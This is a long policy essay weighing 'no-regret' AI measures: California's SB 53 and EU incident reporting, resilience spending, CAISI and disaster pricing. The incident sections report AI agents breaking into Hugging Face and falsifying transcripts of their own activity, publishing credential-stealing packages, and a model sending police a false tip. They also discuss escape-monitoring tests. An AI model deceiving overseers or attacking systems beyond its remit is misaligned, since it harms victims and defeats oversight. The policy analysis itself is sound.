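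Studies of two local programmes were more encouraging. After Montreal introduced a heat action plan in 2004, fewer people died on hot days, and older and poorer residents benefited most. After New York lowered its threshold for heat alerts in 2008, fewer older people went to hospital with heat illness. A badly chosen threshold can miss much of the danger. *Global Warming and the Elderly* reports that in Shanghai, where officials issued warnings at a single threshold of 35 °C, 58.2% of heat-related deaths occurred on days without a warning.

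Too many warnings can also do harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. Residents may have learned to ignore warnings, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents took shelter, and that residents' estimates of the rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Warnings also take up time. Between 1996 and 2004, Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings, which *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values at $2.7 billion a year.

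A cheap warning system can be worthwhile even if it seldom works. *Are heat warning systems effective?* (Toloo, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 15 studies, six of which reported fewer deaths after a system began. One study estimated that heat warnings cost $210,000 to run and saved 117 lives, a benefit it valued at $468 million. At that value of $4 million per life, saving one person would have covered the cost many times over.

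### What California requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those above its compute threshold, and places extra duties on large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, contains four main duties to publish or report:

| Duty | Who must comply | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large developers | Review it yearly, and publish and justify major changes within 30 days |
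| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with summaries of risk assessments from large ones | By the time of release |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |

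If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a transparency report with a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a frontier model. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from published documents, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

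Incident reports are confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews them and can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The public gets only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

Enforcement of SB 53 is fairly weak. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. If a company thinks the attorney general has a 10% chance of finding an unreported incident, the expected penalty for hiding it is at most $100,000. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so it must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

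That makes whistleblowers important, but the law protects them unevenly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report a violation of SB 53. It protects those who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they are "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear who belongs to this group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer with no safety duties may notice a dangerous incident before the safety team does, but if the law doesn't require the company to report it, the engineer has no violation of SB 53 to disclose.

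### An incident outside the definition

SB 53's first major test came when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A critical safety incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
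2. A catastrophic risk does actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

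Nobody appears to have been hurt in July, which rules out the first and third descriptions, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth fits best because some of the roughly 1,200 AI agents involved, 700 of which took part in the attack, falsified the transcripts of their own activity. OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than their honesty, so the exception for tests may not apply. But OpenAI would still have had to judge whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In its recommendations for California, which appear alongside *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, LawAI argues that a developer can't make that judgement with confidence.

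The definition can also exclude events that would alarm people with almost any view of AI. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer might not have to report it, because the theft itself injured nobody. By the time someone was injured, it would be too late for the developer's own government to warn anyone.

The quarterly summaries of internal risk may reveal some of these events, but a developer has to submit only the assessments it chose to carry out, so it can limit what it tells the state by investigating less.

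### Europe's uncertain duty

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for the most capable models. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

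LawAI doubts that this definition covers the July incident. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses, and did not revise it when they added rules for the underlying models. Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. California counts intangible property, but only above a $1 billion threshold.

The European Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, as does the Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. One of the Commission's examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI takes this to suggest that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. If so, the Hugging Face incident would qualify as a serious incident, but neither the guidelines nor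 the Code binds the courts.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, since it generally applies to models on the EU market. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the July breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, during the incident but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the incident under the Act, and that a proper report then had to cover the internal model too. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting.

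The Code requires much more information than SB 53. Signatories must describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. SB 53 makes updates optional and, as LawAI notes, requires only the date of the incident, the reason it meets the definition, whether the developer was using the model internally, and a brief description of what happened.

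Reporting requirements help only when a company decides that an incident qualifies. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty is at least part of the reason.

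### What followed the July disclosure

The response to the Hugging Face incident is good evidence that disclosure can lead to action. OpenAI described the incident publicly, and METR published an investigation in August. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that after a wave of such incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State officials began to revise the law, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting.

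Little of this can be credited to SB 53, because the law did not require the report. The incident was also unusually dramatic, and its well-known victim could have made it public. A confidential report about a thwarted break-in might not have led to any action. Mandatory reporting matters most for incidents that a company would rather keep quiet, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

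Many of the same people would still have acted if AI were an ordinary technology. Hugging Face needed to secure its systems whether the intruder was an early sign of catastrophe or a badly supervised program. The owners of the software library and the health portal also had reason to find out what happened either way.

### How LawAI would change the law

LawAI recommends seven amendments to SB 53, in order of priority:

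1. Require a report whenever a model gets round its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, or someone steals unreleased weights, whether or not anyone is harmed.
2. Let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of incident without waiting for new legislation.
3. Make developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.
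4. Add near misses, and any other incident that the developer itself considers important for public safety, public health or national security.
5. Give the state power to demand records and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and publish its findings.
6. Replace the summaries of internal risk with full quarterly reports, and require an update within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially.
7. Let the state share reports with other states and send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness.

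The first change would do the most to fix the definition, because it replaces a prediction about catastrophe with observable events. LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The 15-day deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report. Anthropic, for instance, took two months to detect and report the false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police.

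The investigation and alert powers matter most for what happens after a report arrives. Under SB 53, the state currently can't require a technical investigation or a follow-up report, or warn another developer that its models might escape in the same way. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that to make good use of reports, a government body needs secure storage, technical skill, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports but gives it few ways to respond.

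LawAI's near-miss proposal is a harder choice. Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than disasters, but trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. The tornado studies suggest caution about frequent public warnings, whereas a few specialists reading a report can dismiss a false alarm without asking a whole county to take shelter. The state could collect near-miss reports widely while issuing public alerts sparingly.

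### Claims too vague to check

A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that once-hypothetical AI risks were now documented. Models had discovered and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Singer and colleagues defend the law as a way out of the dilemma of acting too early or too late, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had raised in 2025. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims.

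Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But they think California still needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also think the way California sorts incident reports could shape its risk management for years. They mainly offer guidance on carrying out the law, and can't yet draw on the state's first public summary of incidents. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the office that receives the reports.

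Cotra argues that a problem arises earlier, because companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too general to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to know whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

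An auditor can do little with a company's statement that its monitoring is "robust". If the company instead reported that its monitor caught 900 of 1,000 simulated escape attempts, and described how it simulated them, another laboratory could repeat the experiment and look for the kinds of attempts the monitor missed.

Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence before anyone builds a system of audits around the existing claims. Competitors could then copy methods that work, which legal and social barriers rarely let them learn about privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge whether an evaluator had done a good job or been too friendly to the company. Even METR, where she works, accepts some limits on disclosure. Its Hugging Face report described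 its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

Cotra's argument exposes a weakness in SB 53, which penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. A promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise to test every model monthly, so the penalty gives lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer. A minimum standard for what each framework must measure would reduce this problem, though her account suggests that nobody yet knows enough to set a complete one.

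### What reporting costs

Staff time is probably the smallest cost. If LawAI's wider definition produced 200 reports a year, and each took a company 50 hours at $200 an hour, the industry would spend $2 million a year. At 10 hours per report, the state would need about one full-time expert to read them. Investigating the serious ones would take more people, but California could still afford a handful of investigations a year.

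A more serious drawback is that reports could expose secrets. As with compute reports, spies could steal them and might learn how a company trains its models or where its security is weak. Kolt and colleagues propose giving commercially sensitive details only to the government, while sharing information about risks and safeguards with other developers that also contribute reports. SB 53's confidentiality rules already reduce the danger of exposure, but each additional recipient increases it.

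Publicity can also help attackers. An account of how an AI agent escaped might show a criminal which tools to use, or reveal a flaw that other companies haven't repaired. Software companies deal with a similar problem by repairing flaws before publishing the details. LawAI's confidential alerts would let AI companies do the same before a public account is released.

Companies may also report defensively, burying an important fact under pages of harmless detail or describing a break-in as "unexpected network activity". Aviation regulators reduce this temptation by protecting people from sanctions when they report incidents, and LawAI suggests that European officials adopt a softer version. Full immunity would go too far if it let a company behave recklessly and escape punishment by confessing. A narrower rule could bar officials from using the report itself as evidence but let them penalise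 misconduct they prove in other ways.

### How often someone has to act

In the invented example, the AI reporting rule cost 1 and reduced harm by 9 in the misuse world. If that reduction depends on someone responding to the reports, the rule breaks even when people respond effectively to one serious report in nine. Like a heat warning, the rule can be worth having even if most reports lead to no effective response.

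Incident reporting is a good candidate for a "no-regret" policy in the oldest sense of the term. AI agents have already tried to steal credentials and have broken into other organisations' computers, so reports would be useful even if AI never caused a catastrophe. Public test results also benefit people who think AI is overhyped, because the results make exaggerated claims about a product harder to sustain.

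But SB 53 may not meet the strict definition of no-regret. Its first public summary could truthfully list no critical safety incidents for a year in which AI agents attacked several organisations. Readers reassured by this would be worse informed than if the state had published nothing. Suppose this false security adds 2 units of harm in the misuse world. The rule would then break even only if people responded effectively to one serious report in three, instead of one in nine. Reporting observable events would remove much of this problem, but leaks and careless publicity could still do net harm in some scenarios.

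Reporting alone can also fall far short of the best choice. If AI could cause severe harm within months, a confidential report that an office files away does much less good than stopping the dangerous work. Reporting comes closer to the best choice if officials can investigate at once, warn other developers and refer the case to someone with authority to halt the system. It is low-regret if officials have those powers and reportable incidents include dangerous events that haven't injured anyone. In its first year, California's law imposed little burden and was better than secrecy in many cases, but its incident reporting was too narrow to make the law low-regret.

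## Whether resilience spending and government expertise pay off without a catastrophe

An office that receives incident reports needs staff who understand them, and the hospitals and software companies it warns need ways to protect themselves. Taxpayers would fund much of this work. To be "no-regret" in the oldest sense, the spending has to be worthwhile even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that resilience meets this standard, and there are many figures on a similar claim about climate adaptation.

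### Returns without a disaster

The World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, collected economic appraisals from 2014 to 2024 of 320 climate adaptation projects in 12 countries. The projects cost $133 billion. According to WRI's *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation*, they should produce $1.4 trillion in benefits over ten years, or about $10.50 for each dollar spent, with average returns of 20 to 27% a year.

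Many of these benefits don't depend on a disaster happening. In Fortaleza, Brazil, for example, a restored wetland soaks up stormwater and also gives residents a park. WRI (2025) reports that more than 50% of the benefits would arrive even without a climate disaster, and an article by WRI puts the share at over 65%. Those shares would amount to between $5.25 and $6.80 for each dollar spent.

However, these are planners' forecasts from before the projects were built. In *The macroeconomic case for investing in climate adaptation*, Rising, Godfrey and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still need to measure what such projects achieve. Their own review found a median benefit of about $4 per dollar, far below WRI's figure, which divides total benefits by total costs and so gives large projects more weight.

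The difference matters if projects fall as far short of their forecasts as home insulation did in Michigan, where savings were about 30% of the prediction. At that rate, WRI's lower figure of $5.25 per dollar spent would fall to about $1.60, which still exceeds the cost. But if each dollar returns $4 and half of that depends on a disaster, the other $2 would fall to 60 cents, which is less than the dollar spent.

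Michigan may be an unusually bad case. In the Pacific Resilience Program, planners forecast a 19% return on early warning systems, and the return at completion was 14.9%, counting only directly quantifiable benefits. In *Optimism Bias and World Bank Project Performance*, Ika and Feeny (2022) found that about 60% of more than 2,800 World Bank projects were prone to optimism bias. Yet in *Learning at Scale*, Lall, Su and Vagliasindi (2026) calculate that 2,500 of the bank's infrastructure projects had a median return of 18.5% after completion. That median may be too high, because an earlier review by the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that staff recalculated returns less often for projects that had gone badly. Forecasts are often too optimistic, but the evidence doesn't suggest that the typical project loses money.

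Large side benefits can also distract from a measure's original purpose. Rising and colleagues point out that a measure with many side benefits may do little to reduce the risk itself, and that ordinary development spending could often have provided the same benefits. For example, a good park that absorbs hardly any stormwater can still leave the neighbourhood exposed to floods.

### A sea wall that worked

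Ghana built the Ada Sea Defence System to protect the coast near the mouth of the Volta River from erosion. The walls worked, and the protected land became attractive to investors. *(Mal)Adaptation opportunism* (Owusu-Daaku, 2018) describes how the community of Kewunor then faced displacement by a property company. Four years later, AFP's article *Maladaptation* reported that a large developer, working closely with the local government, had taken over a fishing village's land for luxury beachfront chalets. Owusu-Daaku told AFP that the residents had lost their place on the land.

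An economic appraisal can leave out this kind of loss completely. Suppose a wall costs $5 million and raises the value of the land behind it by $20 million. The appraisal records a net gain of $15 million whether the villagers still own the land or a developer has taken it from them. The wall can therefore be "no-regret" for the country even if the villagers it was supposed to protect lose their homes without any storm. Granting them secure land rights before construction would have made it much harder for anyone else to take the gain.

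allAfrica's *Ghana's Coastal Defences Fuel Inequality, Displace Communities* describes a study which found that a sea wall at Keta, elsewhere on the same coast, reduced local flooding but worsened erosion further east, outside the protected area, displacing families. The wall also helped Keta itself less than some people had hoped. A former municipal employee quoted in the World Bank's *Fighting coastal erosion in Keta area* said that it protected what was left of the town but did not revive it or provide livelihoods.

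### What AI resilience would cost

A world where AI proves ordinary would still have epidemics, criminals and computer failures, and probably many AI accidents too. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) expects AI agents to cause frequent accidents as companies connect them to complicated systems, though most of these accidents would be far too small to count as catastrophes. Resilience would help a country keep more of what it gains from AI. For example, a country that gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents ends up behind one that gains 80 and loses 10.

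Jackson thinks resilience would mainly protect profits and competitive positions in relatively good futures, but could determine whether organisations or even nations survive in bad ones. His scenarios leave out how gains and losses are shared within a country, so an AI equivalent of the Ghanaian village would not show up in them.

The Institute for Progress lists resilience and expertise among its low-regret recommendations. It prices only some of them:

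| Measure | Price | Benefit if AI proves ordinary | Added benefit if AI proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of new pathogens | $80 million a year | Faster response to natural outbreaks | Faster response to an engineered virus |
| Stockpiles and standby vaccine factories | Not stated | Supplies for a natural pandemic | Protection while scientists develop a specific treatment |
| Cleaner indoor air | Not stated | Fewer colds and less flu | Slower spread of an unknown airborne virus |
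| Repair of widely used software | Not stated | Fewer break-ins by human hackers | Fewer weaknesses for AI agents to exploit |
| Highly secure data centre | $37–50 million for a pilot, $277–345 million at full scale | Safer computing for sensitive government work | Models that are harder to steal and less likely to escape during tests |
| A larger CAISI | At least $84 million a year | Better purchasing and better-designed rules | Officials who can recognise a danger and advise on it |

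The Institute gives no benefit-cost ratio for any of these measures. The nearest climate figures are encouraging but cover rather different work. WRI's health projects had a forecast return of over 78%, the highest of any sector, but its example from Kenya consists of cash transfers, nutritional advice and community health workers. Returns on that kind of work are weak evidence of the value of looking for unknown viruses in sewage.

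### Defences against disease

The $80 million would add metagenomic sequencing to the existing surveillance of travellers, wastewater and patients. This method reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so unlike a conventional test for a particular pathogen, it can detect a virus that nobody knew to look for.

At $4 million per life, the value implied by the study of heat warnings, this programme would pay for itself by saving 20 lives a year. It might save that many in flu and other ordinary outbreaks, even if AI never contributes to one. But detecting a new virus saves lives only if health officials respond. If they respond effectively to only one warning in four, the programme would have to produce warnings that could save 80 lives a year if officials responded effectively to all of them.

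Cleaner air protects people without anyone having to detect an outbreak or respond to it. The Institute wants the government to run large trials of glycol vapours and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs in the air. If clean air cost $50 per office worker a year and a day of sick leave cost an employer $250, the equipment would break even by preventing one sick day a year for every five workers. Running trials first is sensible because a failed trial wastes much less money than installing ineffective equipment in thousands of buildings.

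Standby vaccine factories are harder to justify without a pandemic. The Institute recommends "warm-base" manufacturing, keeping a plant and its staff ready to increase production quickly. Like Melbourne's desalination plant, such a factory costs money even when it isn't needed. Making routine vaccines there would recover some of the cost and keep the staff in practice. A factory that can make only one kind of product would be useful in only one kind of emergency.

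If AI helps people make biological weapons, these defences become far more valuable but may be too weak. The Institute argues that attacks are faster and cheaper than defences and that AI helps attackers more. An attacker mainly lacks knowledge, which AI can supply, while a defender needs factories, equipment and trials, which take time. This is a good reason to start building defences before the danger is certain, and to screen DNA orders, since preventing an attack may be much easier than containing one.

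DNA screening has fewer everyday benefits than clean air because it helps only if somebody tries to misuse DNA. If nobody tried, laboratories would face minor delays and paperwork for no benefit, so screening is better described as low-regret than as no-regret.

### Tools that defenders and attackers share

The Institute's "Operation Patchlight" would use AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. Its "Great Refactor" would translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The Institute expects the second project to save billions of dollars in cybersecurity costs. Neither project's value depends on AI launching attacks on its own, because human criminals already exploit the same flaws.

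The timing depends more on AI. The Institute predicted that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, known for its hacking abilities, by the end of 2026. Repairing software flaws therefore gives more lasting protection than restricting American models, which helps only for a while.

But an AI system that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and a public repair can show attackers where the old version was weak. If 1,000 hospitals use the same flawed software and 900 promptly install the repair, those 900 become safer, but the other 100 are more exposed than before. The 100 are likely to be those with the smallest technical staffs. The programme does more good than harm overall, but its budget should cover installing repairs as well as finding flaws.

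Giving defenders early access also helps. A US government programme lets some of them use a new model for 30 days before its wider release. A month is useful to a cloud company with a large security team, but a town hall may need longer just to hire a contractor. The Institute is more hopeful about software than about biology, because the human immune system can't be updated as quickly as software.

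Some defensive tools could harm people even if they never stop an attacker. The Institute proposes a national system in which internet, cloud, financial and security companies would share data to track AI attacks across thousands of targets. Unlike a project that repairs public code, this system would need data that could also reveal what ordinary customers do online. A government that faced few AI attacks might be tempted to use the system against protesters or for minor tax offences. Such misuse would be a serious loss even if AI proves ordinary, so the system is no-regret only if the law limits what companies collect, how long they keep it and who can search it.

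### Experts who can check the companies

The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI could employ 184 people on an annual budget of $84 million, or about $457,000 each including equipment and other costs. It regards this budget as a minimum, because managing a response to automated AI research would probably require far more staff. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, recommended $50 million to $100 million.

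If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, CAISI's experts could still test products before agencies buy them and explain which risks deserve less attention. If the federal government spent $10 billion a year on AI, the experts would cover their cost by preventing $84 million of waste, or 0.84% of that spending. That seems achievable, though nobody has measured how much waste they would prevent. Their advice could also save companies money by helping Congress avoid a rule that burdens them without making anyone safer.

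If AI does prove dangerous, the same people could judge whether a model is as capable as its developer believes and advise officials on when to act. The trial with 153 novices shows why this judgement matters, since it found less danger than written tests had suggested. Their advice helps only if the person receiving it has the power and willingness to use it, so the Institute considers a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official more important than CAISI's size.

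Some of the Institute's other proposals could weaken CAISI's independence. It wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies and to sign contracts with the companies, for example to subsidise the computing power their safety teams use. These staff would learn things that aren't in any written report, but they would also depend on the companies for access, and some would hope to work for them later. An agency that tests a company's model while paying for its safety work also has an incentive to report that the work is going well.

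Regulatory capture of this kind could make public expertise worse than useless, because people would trust a company's claims more after a government office had endorsed them. CAISI could reduce this risk by rotating its staff, separating those who award contracts from those who test models, and publishing the reasons for its judgements. It could also require a waiting period before officials join a company they have evaluated, although this might discourage some good candidates. If the government relied entirely on the companies' own experts, it would face the same conflict of interest and have nobody to notice it.

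The Institute also wants CAISI to advise on export controls. A company might then share less with CAISI's testers, for fear that an impressive result would lead to restrictions on its foreign sales. If CAISI promised to use confidential test results only for safety, companies could be more open, but officials would lose information they might want for trade policy.

### Pricing a disaster in advance

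Public spending on AI risk would be easier to judge if someone estimated what the feared disasters would cost. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors propose a way to do this, based on terrorism insurance. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, Congress created a programme in which insurers must offer terrorism cover and the federal government shares extreme losses. Since 2016 the Treasury has run an annual "data call", which asks insurers what specific hypothetical attacks would cost.

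The 2026 scenario begins with terrorists exploding a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia at about the same time as malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the exact location, the kinds of buildings affected and assumptions about how quickly the cloud service returns. They estimate the total losses, then work out how much they and the government would have to pay. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

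Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the government to run the same exercise for AI. Insurers normally set prices using past losses, but there are none for the worst AI disasters. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from experience. They propose having one group imagine and refine disaster scenarios and another estimate the damage.

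The exercise needs many insurers to take part. All but small insurers must take part in the terrorism data call, and at least 90% respond. More than 700 companies took part in 2017, according to estimates that Carpenter and colleagues cite, compared with 57 in a 2023 scenario exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

The terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, not counting the insurers' own work. If 700 companies each spent 100 hours on an AI scenario at $200 an hour, that would add $14 million. The total would still be small, and much of the work would be useful even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, because a cloud failure costs hospitals and banks about the same whether terrorists, a software error or an AI agent caused it.

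One reader replied that insurers had already declined to cover AI risk because nobody could quantify it. Carpenter and colleagues answer that people said the same about terrorism in late 2001, and that a healthy market has since developed. But that market doesn't show that the data call works, because the federal guarantee began 14 years before the data call and probably did much more to attract insurers. An AI data call without a guarantee might produce good estimates but very little insurance.

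Carpenter and colleagues also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears. It might do so if insurers find that a frightening scenario would do limited damage. But estimating the damage from an event doesn't show how likely the event is. A disaster that would cost $240 billion has an average annual loss of $24 million if the odds are one in 10,000 a year, and $2.4 billion if they are one in 100. The sceptic and the pessimist could agree on the $240 billion and still disagree about how much to spend, though they would know that their remaining disagreement was about the odds.

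The choice of scenarios could mislead people too. Officials could ask only about spectacular disasters to justify a larger budget, or only about small ones to argue for less regulation. Insurers may also know little about uninsured people, so a disaster in a poor district could look cheaper than it would be. A mix of severe and moderate scenarios, chosen partly by outsiders, would make the results more credible.

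### What else the money could buy

A programme can be a poor use of money even if its benefits exceed its cost. Suppose the $80 million for sequencing saves 25 lives a year, while the same sum spent on nurses would save 40. If each life is valued at $4 million, sequencing passes the oldest no-regret test, because the lives it saves each year are worth $100 million. But it saves 15 fewer lives than nurses would in every year without an unusual outbreak. If an engineered virus appeared and early sequencing could save thousands of people, choosing nurses would be the greater mistake.

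Rising and colleagues raise the same problem in climate policy, where targeted protection can divert money from economic development. In AI policy, the problem grows with the budget. The first few dozen experts at CAISI may transform what the government knows, but the thousandth would add much less. So the fact that an $84 million agency is good value doesn't support Winter and Bullock's willingness to spend "an almost unlimited amount."

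Software repair, a moderate CAISI budget and an annual disaster-pricing exercise are the easiest to defend if AI proves ordinary, because they either address failures that already happen or cost very little. Pathogen surveillance probably belongs with them, if health officials act on its findings. Standby factories and a full-scale secure data centre are closer to insurance, since much of their value depends on an emergency or a serious attempt at theft. A government can limit its regret by starting with the data-centre pilot, which would cost at most $50 million, and paying for the full-scale version only if the pilot works and the need becomes clearer.

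## Whether modest first steps lead to stronger measures

Starting with a pilot and postponing the decision on the full version limits regret only if somebody eventually makes that decision. A small step can satisfy the public's wish for action, so that nobody demands a larger one. It can also make the larger step easier by training staff, producing data and creating supporters. In the invented example, the reporting rule loses its whole benefit in the severe-risk world if it makes strict limits about 17 percentage points less likely. If it makes them 10 points more likely, its benefit there rises from 10 to 16.

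### How one step can replace the next

The psychologist Elke Weber described the first pattern in the 1990s, in a study of farmers in Illinois. Farmers who were worried about climate change could change how they farmed, change how they sold their crops, or support government action, but those who had done one tended not to do the others. Weber called this "single-action bias". Her explanation is that the first action relieves the worry, which removes the motive for a second even if the danger remains.

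Weber and two colleagues later reported a similar pattern in Argentina, where farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. But a farmer with a full grain store may need insurance less. Surveys like these can't distinguish a bias from a sensible decision to take no further measures.

Experiments can provide better evidence. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants, and the government urged people to save electricity while it debated a higher tax on carbon emissions. The political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed more than 12,000 people and asked a random group to report their own energy-saving actions before giving their opinion of the tax. This group supported the tax less than the others did. The effect was larger among people who had done more to save energy, and a follow-up experiment suggested that reporting these actions had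 made individual effort seem sufficient.

David Hagmann and two colleagues tested whether one policy can reduce support for another, which is closer to the question about AI laws. In six experiments published in 2019, they asked people whether they supported a carbon tax. Some participants could also choose a "nudge" that would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Offering the nudge reduced support for the tax, including in an experiment with people who worked on policy. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the effect disappeared, and participants still liked the nudge just as much.

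Other experiments found no such effect, or the opposite. In Germany, researchers gave more than 650 people the chance to spend real money on offsetting carbon emissions. Participants who had first learned about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere bought more offsets than the others, whereas they would have bought fewer if the prospect of a quick fix had made them complacent. A 2019 review of 22 studies found that encouraging one green habit slightly strengthened people's intention to adopt others but slightly reduced how much they actually did so.

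So displacement occurs in some settings, but nobody can convert a change in survey answers into a change in the chance that a legislature passes a law. The experiments also measure opinions within minutes, so they can't capture the effect of an agency spending three years learning how to do its job. They are also weak evidence about the few officials and executives who decide most AI policy. Hagmann's result does suggest that lawmakers could take the easy precaution of admitting how little a modest rule will do.

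The evidence that modest first steps can lead to stronger measures comes from history. Germany guaranteed high prices for renewable electricity, which gave companies, workers and landowners an interest in further climate policy. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in Science in 2015 that support for green industries commonly came before carbon prices, and made them politically possible by building a coalition for them. That is plausible, but places that subsidise wind farms also have voters who care about the climate, and might have adopted a carbon price anyway.

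### Plans that name the next step

Planners can use an adaptation pathway instead of leaving the second step to public mood. They set out a sequence of measures and specify in advance the signal that will trigger each one.

Britain's Environment Agency published the best-known example, the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, in 2012. The plan covers about 1.4 million people in and around London. The agency expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100 but could not rule out 2.7 metres. Defences built for 2.7 metres would be a huge waste if the sea rose by only 90 centimetres, so the agency chose to maintain and raise the existing walls first. Later it can improve the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that closes the river to high tides, or build a new barrier downstream.

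Officials track ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. They count back from the date when the current defences would become inadequate, allowing years for design and construction. The agency wants the barrier replaced or upgraded by 2070, so it has to choose between the two by 2040.

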